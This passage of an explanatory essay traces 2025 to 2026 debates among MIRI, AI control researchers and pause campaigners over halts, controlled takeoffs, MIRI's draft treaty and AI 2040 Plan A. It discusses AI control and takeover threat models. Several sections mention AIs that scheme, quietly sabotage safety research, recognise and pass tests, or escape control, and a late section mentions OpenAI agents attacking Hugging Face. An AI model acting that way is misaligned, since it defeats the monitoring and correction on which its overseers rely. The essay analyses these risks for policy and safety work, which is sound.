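Bensinger also disputed MacAskill's account of the book. He cited Joe Collman's explanation that Yudkowsky and Soares consider present-day alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. This is a milder judgement than critics often attribute to them, and it leaves a reason to do the work. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that the work was insufficient, even with help from roughly human-level AIs and extra time gained through control or deals with misaligned AIs. He saw no reason to think that only a global moratorium could make a meaningful difference. The pause supporter asked in reply why anyone should be confident that all this would be enough.

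Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had badly misread MacAskill's review, and that MacAskill did worry about a takeover and favoured regulation. He thought people at MIRI often heard "this will probably be fine, because of Y" as a claim that Y was a plan guaranteed to work. Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident, though he thought MacAskill had played down his own worries. If Shlegeris was right about MacAskill's views, Bensinger said, then MacAskill agreed with MIRI on most of what it cared about, such as that governments should monitor computing power and might one day need to stop the race. This agreement mattered far more to Bensinger than whether the risk was 20 percent or much higher. Shlegeris answered that the book centred on the much stronger claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so reviewers were entitled to respond to that claim.

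### Rejecting the plan but not the research

MIRI's official position in 2025 was that nobody should rely on unaligned AIs to align superintelligence, so it rejected the plan that control research is often supposed to serve. It did not, however, call for the research to stop in *The Problem*. Its harshest remark about existing work was that the industry's alignment efforts were minimal and often looked like a fig leaf to ward off regulation. Ellen had used a similar complaint to argue against safety jobs at AI companies, but MIRI was at least partly complaining that the companies do too little.

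The people at MIRI who discussed control research supported it. Barnett and Scher included it in an agenda they wanted others to take up, and the editor who called the optimists' stories wild still supported Redwood. These are the views of a team and of individuals, but they all suggest tolerating control research as a hedge. Yudkowsky's position is less clear, because he attacked the hope that experiments on weaker AIs would be enough but didn't say whether researchers should stop doing them.

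Some MIRI staff wanted more experiments. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, the MIRI alignment researcher Max Harms largely agreed that superintelligence would bring doom by default. He thought developers might be able to train an AI to care only about letting people correct it, and he was looking for collaborators because almost nobody had tested the idea.

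## Autumn 2025: ranked fallback plans against a global shutdown

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* sorted fallback plans by how much political will they need. Barnett and Scher had compared MIRI's four scenarios by how dangerous each would be, while Greenblatt focused more on what to do if nobody gets to choose the scenario.

His Plan A requires the most will. Governments agree to stop racing, spread AI development over a longer period and invest heavily in safety and security. In Plan B, the US government helps American companies stay ahead of their rivals, and the companies use some of that lead for safety work. Plan C relies on one leading company that is willing to use its own, shorter lead the same way. Plan D is for a leading company like the one in Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside*, where a few worried employees do what they can.

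Greenblatt gave each situation a probability and estimated the risk of an AI takeover within it. The overall risk is the average of those estimates, weighted by probability. This calculation explains why someone who would much prefer Plan A might still work on Plan D. Suppose, using invented figures rather than Greenblatt's, that a strong agreement has a 10 percent chance of happening and leaves a 10 percent risk of takeover, while every other situation leaves a 40 percent risk. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 37 percent, and 36 of those 37 points come from situations without an agreement. Doubling the chance of an agreement would lower the overall risk by 3 points, while cutting the risk without an agreement from 40 to 35 percent would lower it by 4.5.

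People can forecast a total like this without thinking the risk acceptable. Shlegeris had put the chance of a takeover at about 35 percent that summer. Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, so they see a figure anywhere near Shlegeris's as a reason to stop.

None of Greenblatt's four plans would halt AI development. Plan A is a controlled takeoff, in which governments slow and supervise AI development but let it advance in steps. Halt advocates mostly objected to this plan rather than the other three, because a world able to carry it out might also be able to stop development.

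### Arnold's case that stopping is simpler

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong but was speaking for himself, made that argument the same autumn. He was generally in favour of what he called a global shutdown. He also thought a controlled takeoff would be much better than the status quo, partly because achieving one would make a shutdown easier.

A shutdown and a controlled takeoff both start by moving the world's AI chips to places where inspectors can watch them. A shutdown then forbids frontier development on those chips, while a controlled takeoff continues it slowly and has controlled AIs do a great deal of alignment research. Arnold had heard people dismiss a shutdown as impossible and then recommend a controlled takeoff. He found this odd because the shared first step is already a huge political undertaking, and governments that had managed it would have to be taking AI seriously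 enough to consider other demanding measures.

Arnold also thought the later steps of a controlled takeoff were harder. Officials would have to keep telling safer training runs from more dangerous ones, and resist companies that wanted favours. A company might ask to train a more capable model and submit hundreds of pages of reassuring test results, which somebody would have to judge. Under a shutdown, an inspector mainly has to check whether a large training run is happening. Arnold admitted that a shutdown that also banned research on algorithms would bring back some of these difficulties, since people could argue about whether particular safety research counted, but it would still have a simple rule against large training runs. He wanted people to compare a shutdown with a controlled takeoff that worked, not with one that officials had quietly turned into business as usual.

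Competition also worried Arnold. A company whose rival is about to release a better model has a strong motive to decide that its current safeguards are good enough for the next training run. Arnold thought Anthropic was choosing to stay in this position by opposing serious regulation. He believed AI might be able to help align AI, but he did not believe people would judge the results well under such pressure. Either plan could relieve the pressure if a trusted third party decided when the next run could begin.

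### Secret projects, divided experts and old politicians

One commenter agreed that a shutdown was simpler but thought a controlled takeoff was much more likely. They expected governments to continue their own projects, openly or in secret, even after a treaty banned private research. A reply, apparently from Arnold, asked why cheating would be a bigger problem for a shutdown than for a controlled takeoff. The commenter described a scenario with a few open government projects, in which American and Chinese teams shared results. The commenter said governments would then get some of what they wanted without cheating.

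The commenter also thought disagreement among experts would weaken the case for stopping. Some experts say alignment is almost impossible, while others say it is probably doable if people are careful. The commenter counted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among the optimists, and said he had put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at around 20 percent. A leader who wanted to go ahead could listen to the optimists. The commenter therefore worked on explaining why alignment is hard, which might persuade governments to stop and would help researchers if it didn't.

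Their last reason was that most powerful people are over fifty. Without superintelligence to speed up medical research, they will probably die of natural causes, so they might privately accept a 20 percent chance of extinction for a chance at a much longer life. Another commenter answered that most people wouldn't take even a 5 percent risk of destroying the world to improve their lives and their children's. Others pointed out that a politician can care about younger relatives without any grand theory about future generations, and that many people dismiss radical life extension as science fiction. Less general AI might also deliver the medical advances first. A commenter who was apparently Arnold replied that very few people would find the gamble compelling. Nobody offered evidence of how heads of government think about it, and the commenter who gave this reason admitted that it would depend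 on who was in power.

This commenter still said publicly that humanity should "shut it all down". They were working on alignment because they didn't expect that to happen.

### A smooth takeoff without a deal

Arnold also argued with people who think the world can muddle through with neither a halt nor a controlled takeoff. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), he granted them the optimistic assumptions that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, that researchers learn a lot from experiments on near-human AIs, and that people use controlled AIs to build defences that catch anything trying to seize power. He also assumed that nobody fully solves alignment. Even so, he guessed that most biological humans would be dead 10 to 80 years later, though he considered 80 years very unrealistic.

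He argues that evolution will favor acquisitive AIs. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and some will try to acquire as many resources as they can. These will leave more copies than the others, and their copies will tend to be acquisitive too. While the solar system has untapped resources, there may be enough for everyone, and an agreement might set the Earth aside for humans. Once those resources run out, the agreement has to survive competition among beings that think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, and the AIs' successors have to stay kind even if the first ones were.

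He illustrated this with *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. He tried not to harm the native creatures and once took a long detour to find oil that wasn't under one of their colonies. His factories still encroached on them, the creatures attacked, and he began to see destroying a small colony as sensible and even merciful. He noted that real empires, made up of humans with human values, had done much worse to weaker peoples.

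Arnold thought that smart beings who saw this coming could probably agree to prevent it. They would have to do so while those who cared about anything besides growth were still dominant, so some hard alignment problems would need deep solutions early. He wasn't very confident in the argument, and it doesn't apply to Greenblatt's Plan A, because Arnold assumed that no global deal was possible. He also excluded people who hope to use AI to solve alignment completely from his argument. One commenter described another possibility that Arnold hadn't argued against, in which nobody finds a solution that justifies confidence but the AIs turn out to be aligned anyway.

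A defender of muddling through compared Arnold to somebody who saw an early steam engine in 1712 and tried to plan a permanently good future. That person couldn't have foreseen electricity or nuclear weapons, and a drastic plan would probably have made things worse. The defender also feared that anything powerful enough to provide Arnold's permanent safeguards would be authoritarian. Arnold largely accepted the comparison but thought people could still rule out some plans in advance. Another commenter suspected alignment was futile but still wanted a halt, because each year without superintelligence would give people another year of life.

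### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the text of a possible agreement to halt AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition and make its main decisions unanimously. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 elementary calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and monitor any run above 10^22. They would move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into monitored facilities. They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier. They could respond to a project that broke the ban with sanctions and, as a last resort, a targeted cyber or military attack. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would review the agreement every three years and could leave with 12 months' notice.

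The halt has no fixed length. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They say this may take decades, and that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk compared with the race but might not be enough. They also want time to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

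Scher and colleagues considered the objection that AI could make a long halt unnecessary by automating alignment research. They thought this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious, but called relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Early AIs might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. The early AIs would also have to be aligned or successfully controlled, and Scher and colleagues thought both unlikely at first sight. They want to halt before anyone builds AIs that could automate AI research.

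One reader thought the paper blurred the difference between saying a halt must last decades and saying it might have to, and agreed only with the second claim. The reader also thought a ban on AI research would badly slow alignment research, which could benefit from smarter AIs as assistants and experimental subjects as well as from more time. The draft does allow research that neither advances general capabilities nor undermines verification, and its technical body could authorise some specialised training for safety. But medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so a researcher with a new way to make models honest might have to persuade officials that it wouldn't also make them more capable.

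Scher and colleagues would restrict research because better algorithms would make the limits on chips useless. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To one commenter, the limit seemed too strict, because they calculated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. One of the drafters replied that a less precise number format would double the chips' speed, cutting the time to about 990 years. But if algorithms kept improving threefold every year, after ten years the same 16 chips could do equivalent training in about six days, given enough memory. If the research ban slowed improvement to 20 percent a year, they would need about 160 years after a decade, and about four years after three decades.

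A long halt depends heavily on the research ban, which is probably the hardest part to enforce. In another reply, the team admitted that it didn't yet have good answers on what the detailed research rules should be.

### How different are the two plans?

In the discussion beneath the draft agreement, Arnold said he didn't see much difference between the draft and Plan A once governments had the race under control. The draft would create an international body that could change the rules, and it could let development continue when researchers produced credible evidence that a system was safe. Supporters of Plan A complained that MIRI had no exit plan, but Arnold didn't think theirs was any more definite. He also expected both plans to begin with modest cooperation and build up. He saw no reason to assume that the next two or three steps would be especially difficult if governments had already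 carried out all of Plan A.

His main opponent was a commenter called Thomas, probably Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Thomas replied that if the international body started approving AI development, the world would basically be back in Plan A. He would let the body approve a system based on evidence that people could control it, without proof that it was aligned. He thought MIRI's plan would substantially slow practical safety research, and that it ought to speed that research up instead.

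Another participant in the discussion imagined a government research team that needed more computing power for a safety experiment. The team could ask the international body, which would consult independent experts and might have a data centre built. In the participant's view, both plans allow the experiment, but it would be an exception under MIRI's plan and the normal way to proceed under Plan A.

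Thomas didn't think political difficulty divided the two sides. He thought a shutdown was probably a bit harder to achieve, but might appeal more to people who dislike technology, because a controlled takeoff as he then imagined it would automate much of the economy. He worried more about how long a deal would last. In war games he had played with colleagues, such an arrangement had often broken down. A commenter on Arnold's earlier argument had listed possible causes, including an election, a leader's death and better methods of hiding data centres. The commenter feared a halt would end before automated alignment research was any good, and that AI would then race through the remaining stages almost as dangerously as before. They thought a short halt to prepare for a controlled takeoff was reasonable.

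Arnold answered that governments could halt first and still choose a slow takeoff later. He accepted that this wouldn't help if the political situation worsened in the meantime.

The other main disagreement was about getting useful work from stronger AIs. Thomas thought controlled AIs, including some moderately superhuman ones, could plausibly do research that humanity's survival depended on, though he wasn't confident. If that failed, he would switch to making people more intelligent. Arnold described the sceptics' view that an AI capable of the hard parts of safety research would already be too dangerous to trust.

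A simple calculation shows how the two disagreements are related. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that alignment takes thirty years at human speed but three with controlled AIs. Suppose also that a deal has the same chance of collapsing every year, and that a collapse before the work is finished means catastrophe. The deal then has to last thirty years under a halt but only three under a controlled takeoff. The controlled takeoff also requires the AIs to do sound research without escaping or sabotaging it. The last column shows how likely this must be for the controlled takeoff to be the better choice.

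| Chance of collapse each year | Deal lasts 30 years | Deal lasts 3 years | Chance of useful, controlled AIs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 97% | 76% |
| 3% | 40% | 91% | 44% |
| 6% | 16% | 83% | 19% |

People need to be quite sure of their controlled AIs before giving up a halt under a sturdy deal, but if the deal is fragile, even a poor chance of getting useful work from the AIs may be better than waiting. Greenblatt later co-wrote AI 2040 Plan A, and a comment from its team under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) put the chance of the plan's deal dissolving or badly degrading by 2040 at about 50 percent. That is about 6 percent a year for a deal that starts in 2029.

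The calculation is probably unfair to a halt in some ways. A simple ban might last longer than a complicated deal, and a halt that collapsed after fifteen years would still have provided fifteen years of research. If a controlled takeoff collapsed, the world would already have much more capable AIs. But a controlled takeoff gives governments some of the benefits of AI along the way, so they may have less reason to leave the deal.

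### When Greenblatt would support a stop

Greenblatt thought a stop would be good in some situations. In a separate exchange, someone objected to his view that carefully using a proposed safety plan was probably better for most AI companies than shutting everything down. He replied that if the United States had broad, strong and lasting political will to prevent an AI takeover, it would be good for the government to stop frontier AI progress and greatly accelerate safety research.

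He insisted on lasting political will because somebody would have to manage the return to larger models carefully after a stop, and a government that had lost interest might not bother. Chip factories might keep working during the stop, leaving companies with far more computing power than before. If the government then lifted the restrictions all at once, AI could suddenly become much more capable.

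This was also one of his reasons for not backing rules that slow AI mainly as a side effect. He doubted that governments would follow through on them, and he worried about integrity and legitimacy. A campaigner might, for instance, support strict rules on data centres' water use to delay the next model, while telling the public that the rules were about water.

He added that a single company's decision to stop was a different matter, because the company might believe, correctly or not, that it was more careful than its competitors. He also had some sympathy for people who saw no sense in a pause because they cared only about whether those now alive would live to 120. But he was working on weaker measures mainly because he thought the political will for a proper stop was "very, very far" away.

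## 2025 to 2026: what campaigners ask of safety researchers

Greenblatt would support a stop if governments had lasting political will for one, but he thought this was very far away and worked on weaker measures. PauseAI considers this kind of pessimism part of the problem. In a fundraising essay in summer 2026, its leaders wrote that believing a pause is impossible is self-fulfilling, because this belief is a major reason nobody tries. If they are right, a respected researcher who would prefer a halt but talks only about plans for a world without one makes a halt slightly less likely. Some campaigners have therefore asked safety researchers to do more than produce good research.

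### PauseAI US and "cautious" support

In 2026, PauseAI US held a conference in Washington, trained volunteers to lobby Congress, and scheduled meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty people. A MIRI staff member who attended in a personal capacity wrote down the talking points. The organisers told volunteers to ask first for a global treaty halting frontier AI development. Their points on safety research were that PauseAI US does not work with AI companies, because it thinks work inside them is too vulnerable to capture by the industry, and that "We cautiously support some technical safety work."

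This tolerance is limited. The talking points he recorded don't specify which work PauseAI US supports, and they don't mention AI control. The MIRI staff member thought the group was cautious because some of what people call safety research makes AI more capable, and some depends so heavily on the companies for computing power and access to models that they can influence it. He didn't fully endorse this reasoning or claim to speak for the group's leaders, but he thought it accurately described at least some of the field.

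The second reason could easily apply to control research. A team testing whether monitors catch a scheming AI learns more from the most capable models, which belong to the companies. Redwood advises two of those companies but is independent of them, so PauseAI US could object to its advisory work and still support its experiments without contradicting itself.

One commenter called the position "insane" and thought cautious support was far too little. They complained that PauseAI US treated alignment and capabilities as equally important, and argued that progress on alignment is worth far more. They thought anyone who can imagine a project that would advance alignment should pursue it.

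The MIRI staff member replied that he supported many kinds of alignment research, including much of interpretability, although he expected most of it to fail. He cited attempts to automate AI research as an example of work that did more harm than good, comparing them to a cup containing mostly poison. This is a problem for control researchers, who hope that AIs will do much of the alignment work, because an AI that can do that could probably do most other AI research too.

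The critic's better argument was that worried people who stay out of the field will delay AGI only briefly, because many AI developers see no serious risk and will carry on, helped by ever cheaper computing. If anything stops AGI, the critic argued, it will be an international agreement. Halt campaigners already believe this, so they can't easily claim that avoiding risky safety projects will do much to stop the race. They would need a political reason for caution, such as Ellen's argument that safety teams make companies look responsible.

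Someone replying to the critic gave short timelines as another reason, arguing that capabilities were so far ahead of alignment that even with much more money, researchers probably wouldn't solve alignment in time. That is a good reason to spend additional money on lobbying instead, but it doesn't explain why anyone should be wary of the research.

### The global PauseAI and its use for research

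In its 2026 essay, the global PauseAI called a pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and promised to support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged, so it has no objection in principle to a technical solution. But it wrote that a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. This leaves little room for fallback plans in its own campaign, even if some of its members think other people should write them.

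PauseAI also said that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio help a movement succeed by persuading elites, and that researchers who leave AI companies over safety send an important signal. In this account, experts matter mainly for what they tell the public.

A volunteer with PauseAI Australia gave technical work more credit in a comment on the essay. A safety researcher had apologised for offering advice instead of helping with the campaign, and the volunteer replied that the group relies on technical safety research when it tries to convince politicians. A politician who doubts that an AI would deceive its developers may be swayed by an experiment in which one did, and control researchers run such experiments. Campaigners can use the results even if they think control will never make superintelligence safe.

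Another commenter passed on a worry from a private group chat that, after governments agree to a treaty, AI companies could set up a sham self-regulatory body and win it a say over which research is allowed. The companies could then obtain an exception for "safety research" and use it to continue the race while everyone else had to stop. The commenter still supported campaigning for a halt. A PauseAI staff member agreed that the danger was real, and hoped to reduce it by drafting the treaty carefully and making the demand so clear that people would notice any tampering. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has the same problem, since it permits some safety research and officials would have to tell that apart from other research.

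### Why some people who fear AI don't endorse PauseAI

In 2025, a forum user asked why people who worry about AI did not clearly endorse PauseAI. The user saw no clear way to prevent an existential catastrophe without slowing AI down, and added that a researcher needs very little time to say "PauseAI good".

One respondent believed PauseAI was advocating that a relatively responsible company pause by itself, and said many people in AI safety don't want that. They said many do want governments to slow AI, or to prepare to slow it at a critical point, but often don't see a useful way to work on this themselves. The respondent also thought that pausing AI would always be more popular than any group campaigning for it, because a group has to choose its priorities and how to present them, and each choice alienates some people who like the general idea.

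The first objection is weaker now, because by 2026 PauseAI described its demand as a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause". Leahy, a guest speaker at the Washington conference, recalled telling a hostile congressional staffer that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb. However, PauseAI still protests against individual companies. In February 2026 it helped organise a march in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Researchers who believe their employer is the most careful competitor may not want to endorse such protests.

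The respondent's last reason was that catastrophe isn't certain without a slowdown. The respondent thought that most of the many people whose work reduces the risk with or without a slowdown shouldn't switch to campaigning. Someone else put the chance of doom without a slowdown at 95 to 97 percent, arguing that nearly all possible AIs of this kind would be hostile, so even with a 99 percent accurate test, most of the AIs it approved would be hostile.

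Most AIs that pass an accurate safety test could still be hostile if safe AIs are rare enough. Suppose that one AI in 10,000 is safe and the test is right 99 percent of the time. Out of a million AIs, 99 of the 100 safe ones would pass, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 hostile ones, so an AI that passed would have about a 1 percent chance of being safe. If training makes half of all AIs safe, that chance rises to 99 percent. Developers don't choose at random from all possible AIs, so the argument depends on how much training improves the odds, which the two sides dispute.

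The same commenter called alignment of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, a "blind alley" that people should abandon. The commenter, a forum user who doesn't speak for any campaign, was rejecting most current alignment research outright.

Another commenter criticised PauseAI using an argument from Greenblatt, a control researcher, who had told Kulveit that a scheming AI would probably sabotage a company's work quietly instead of causing a visible disaster. If so, the commenter argued, campaigners will get few of the frightening events they need to change policy. The commenter thought PauseAI did some good, but much less than its supporters claimed. PauseAI expects its best opportunity to come from a sudden event, but says it also needs the public to be organised beforehand. At its conference in the European Parliament, one member agreed with its position but asked for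 more public support.

Some people object to the campaigners' manner. In her talk in Washington, Elmore recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". One critic wrote that they would never donate to PauseAI US while she was associated with it, because of what they described as personal attacks against them and others on social media. The critic also refused to fund the global PauseAI, partly because it shares the name. Another reader went through Elmore's posts and liked much of what they found. The MIRI staff member disagreed with PauseAI US less than he had expected. In the workshop he attended, the trainers concentrated on polite, professional conversations with officials.

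None of these refusals implies opposition to a halt. A researcher might decline to endorse PauseAI because of its protests and still tell a minister that governments should stop the race.

### Two appeals for plain speaking

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Nate Soares asked people who fear AI, especially those in AI policy, to say what they actually believe "loudly and often". He did not mention control research or fallback plans.

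Soares described a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, in a process that could start in as little as three years.

Soares also cited the advance praise for his book with Yudkowsky. They had asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. He admitted that this evidence was partly filtered, because most elected officials and most people working in AI had declined to comment, and famous strangers rarely replied to his emails.

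His other example was SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to protect big companies from competition, because people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He acknowledged that the veto fitted both explanations. The drafter later found the book's endorsements surprising, but pointed out that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

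Soares asked researchers to be honest about their views, not to endorse a halt. A researcher who thinks a halt would be a mistake can satisfy him by saying so. Shlegeris had published his own estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, so it would be hard to accuse him of hiding the danger. In an exchange about speaking to elected officials, he doubted that people he knew were timid for the kind of reason being discussed. Another commenter took the reason he meant to be uncertainty about whether the chance of doom was nearer 25 or 90 percent. Someone else found his view very implausible, because they knew few people who consistently spoke with conviction when the stakes felt high.

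Gabriel Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) is more hostile to technical work. Alfour originated ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers, and he thinks the main obstacle to a ban on superintelligence is that most lawmakers have never heard of the danger. He also thinks people in AI safety keep finding respectable alternatives to telling them. For example, an engineer can join a company's safety department or an organisation that tests models, and a philanthropist can fund either.

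Alfour called this pattern "the Spectre" and considered it harmful because it diverts money and talent. He described technical problems such as interpretability and testing models as "not the bottleneck" while companies are racing. When potential donors asked why he didn't pursue these less controversial projects, he told them such projects don't work. He addressed the safety community generally and did not name AI control, but a control researcher could reasonably think the criticism applied to them.

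His evidence was that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign. A critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among them. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found one who had spoken about superintelligence. That MP's speech drew heavily on Apollo Research's experiments, so the critic argued that people who test AI models must be somewhat useful even to ControlAI.

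ControlAI gained 112 supporters from just over 150 briefings, which suggests that it has little trouble persuading lawmakers, at least those who accept a briefing, to sign a statement. This supports Alfour against the people who told him that politicians couldn't bear to hear about extinction. It doesn't show that his campaign reduces the risk more than technical research does, since signing a statement is much easier for a politician than restricting a profitable industry.

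Alfour replied that he was writing mainly about honesty. He thought people who believe in extinction risks and work in AI policy are dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear. His complaint therefore applies most to researchers who privately expect a catastrophe but describe their work to officials as ordinary product safety, and less to Hobbhahn, who openly called his own fallback plan insufficient.

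Alfour speaks for himself when he attacks technical work. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the official version of the campaign, asks people to design policies against the development of superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and then to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process. Neither step requires anyone to give up safety research.

### What control researchers could sign

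On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which gave researchers a simple way to support a ban without joining a campaign group. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which governments should keep in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. It soon had almost 65,000 signatures, and the institute later counted 134,015.

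Signing the statement does not necessarily mean supporting an immediate halt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), took the statement to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under present conditions. He thought it valuable for everyone to know that many people agreed on this, even if they didn't agree on a specific near-term policy.

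On Mowshowitz's reading, a control researcher could sign without changing their research plans. Control is mainly for early transformative AI, so a researcher could want companies to continue up to human-level AI and use it for safety research, while supporting a ban on anything much more capable. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have stopped companies far earlier.

Greenblatt's conditional support for a stop is more informative than a signature would be, and it partly meets a demand for endorsement. A campaigner could object that he is waiting for political will instead of helping to create it. He could answer that his effort does more good elsewhere.

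### Would control keep working?

One commenter, in a discussion about endorsing a frontier AI company, wanted a pause for a reason that a control researcher might share: to learn whether "incrementally doing control work in tandem with capability growth" could last. A company might control one model, adapt its methods to the next, and so on for years. The commenter wanted to know in advance whether this process would eventually fail, and compared that to designing an aircraft programme in 1930 that would never kill anyone.

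The person they were arguing with expected a pause to be chaotic and too fragile to last several years, and doubted that researchers could do much without the newest models. Researchers might be like engineers trying to make a modern jet engine more reliable by studying only propeller planes from the Second World War. If safety methods had, say, a 25 percent chance of failing on each new generation of AI, researchers would have to test them on every generation.

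The first commenter was willing to accept continual testing and repair if someone could show why the chance of failure would quickly approach zero. The table shows why the speed matters by giving the chance of getting through several generations without an uncaught failure, assuming failures in different generations are independent.

| Chance of failure in each generation | After 4 generations | After 10 | After 100 |
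|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25% | 32% | 6% | Almost zero |
| Always 25%, but tests catch nine failures in ten | 90% | 78% | 8% |
| Starts at 25% and halves each time | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| Starts at 25% and falls slowly (12.5%, 8.3%, 6.25% and so on) | 56% | 45% | 26% |

Good tests make a large difference over a few generations. That is enough for Greenblatt if people can soon hand the work over to trustworthy AIs, but not for a company that intends to keep building more capable AIs indefinitely. The second row is also optimistic, because a more capable AI may recognise the tests and behave well during them.

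A pause might not reveal which row is right, because it would prevent companies from building the new generations of models on which the methods might fail. The first commenter considered experiments on smaller models a critical way to test safety principles. Researchers could train a series of small models during a pause and measure whether failures became rarer, but they would still have to guess whether the trend would continue in larger ones.

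### Leaving the companies

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some people urged safety researchers to resign. One told OpenAI's safety staff to become whistleblowers and wanted MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, to refuse to work with mentors from OpenAI. Another suggested that safety staff at AI companies threaten to quit together or strike unless their employers took strong action to make a halt or AI 2040 Plan A more likely. One commenter thought the staff had to act soon, because AIs would replace them within 3 to 24 months, making such threats useless.

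The chief executive of MATS argued against mass resignation, and disclosed that many of the programme's alumni work at AI companies. He argued partly that a pause is meant to allow more safety work, and that if MATS trained fewer researchers now, fewer people could make use of one. An opponent replied that people learn little at AI companies that would help with the hardest parts of alignment, and could learn it better elsewhere, but conceded that other organisations have few openings.

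Another person defended working at the AI companies because of the computing power available there. The experiments this person found most exciting would each cost tens of millions of dollars on rented machines and would probably need many attempts. The person asked whether anyone could offer 100 teams $100 million worth of computing each, $10 billion in all.

One participant thought that many parts of AI control had potentially serious downsides as well as benefits, but considered some work fairly reliably good, including keeping secure records of what AIs do, keeping their written reasoning readable, and monitoring their actions after the fact. Control researchers recommend all three. These practices can help people discover misbehaviour without necessarily hiding it from the public, so Kulveit's objection applies less strongly to them.

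Another commenter, who had reorganised their life over the previous six months to campaign for a pause, disagreed about its purpose. They wanted society to decide what kind of future it wanted before anyone released superintelligence, even if researchers had solved alignment. This campaigner considered solving alignment necessary but far from sufficient, whereas the MIRI writer's enthusiasm for government intervention depended on pessimism about alignment.

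## July to December 2026: responses to the AI 2040 slowdown plan and to escaped agents

AI 2040 Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. One advocate of a strike by safety staff had named the plan alongside a halt. It is a fallback because AI development would continue under it, though governments would slow that development by treaty and then stop it for several years before anyone built superintelligence.

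The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A* thread lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist, and the plan depends on AI control at its most dangerous stage. *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project post that launched the plan, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted.

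### From a deal to superintelligence

Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan but is not a listed author, described it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The scenario begins in the late 2020s, when several alarming episodes convince the American government that it can't manage AI while racing China. The president proposes a joint regime, and China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

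Neither country trusts the other, so they need a deal that works even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace the chips already sold through customer records and the power consumption of large data centres. Then they move nearly all of these chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

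The plan also requires AI companies to publish their research, including how they design, train and align their models, though the models' weights and customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo explained the reasons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in late July. Outsiders could spot unsafe methods, and the public would know what values a company was training into its AIs. Publication would also make it less profitable to invent better algorithms, since competitors could copy them. The authors want most progress to come from adding chips, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them.

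Each country would make it easy for the other to destroy its new data centres. The United States might build its centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that an attack on the machines would kill nobody and wouldn't start a world war. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the chips they had added under it, and the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped.

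In the early 2030s, the two governments would raise the permitted level of AI capability together, and companies would keep training and selling models below it. In the mid-2030s, the governments would pause at AIs as capable as top human experts. The economy might still double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work. The rest would live on a dividend funded by the AIs' output.

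Vast numbers of these AIs would work on alignment during the pause. Nobody could be sure that the AIs themselves were aligned, so Alexander says the safety case rests mainly on control. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search visitors for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the expert AIs did and report anything suspicious to people, while testers constantly looked for security holes.

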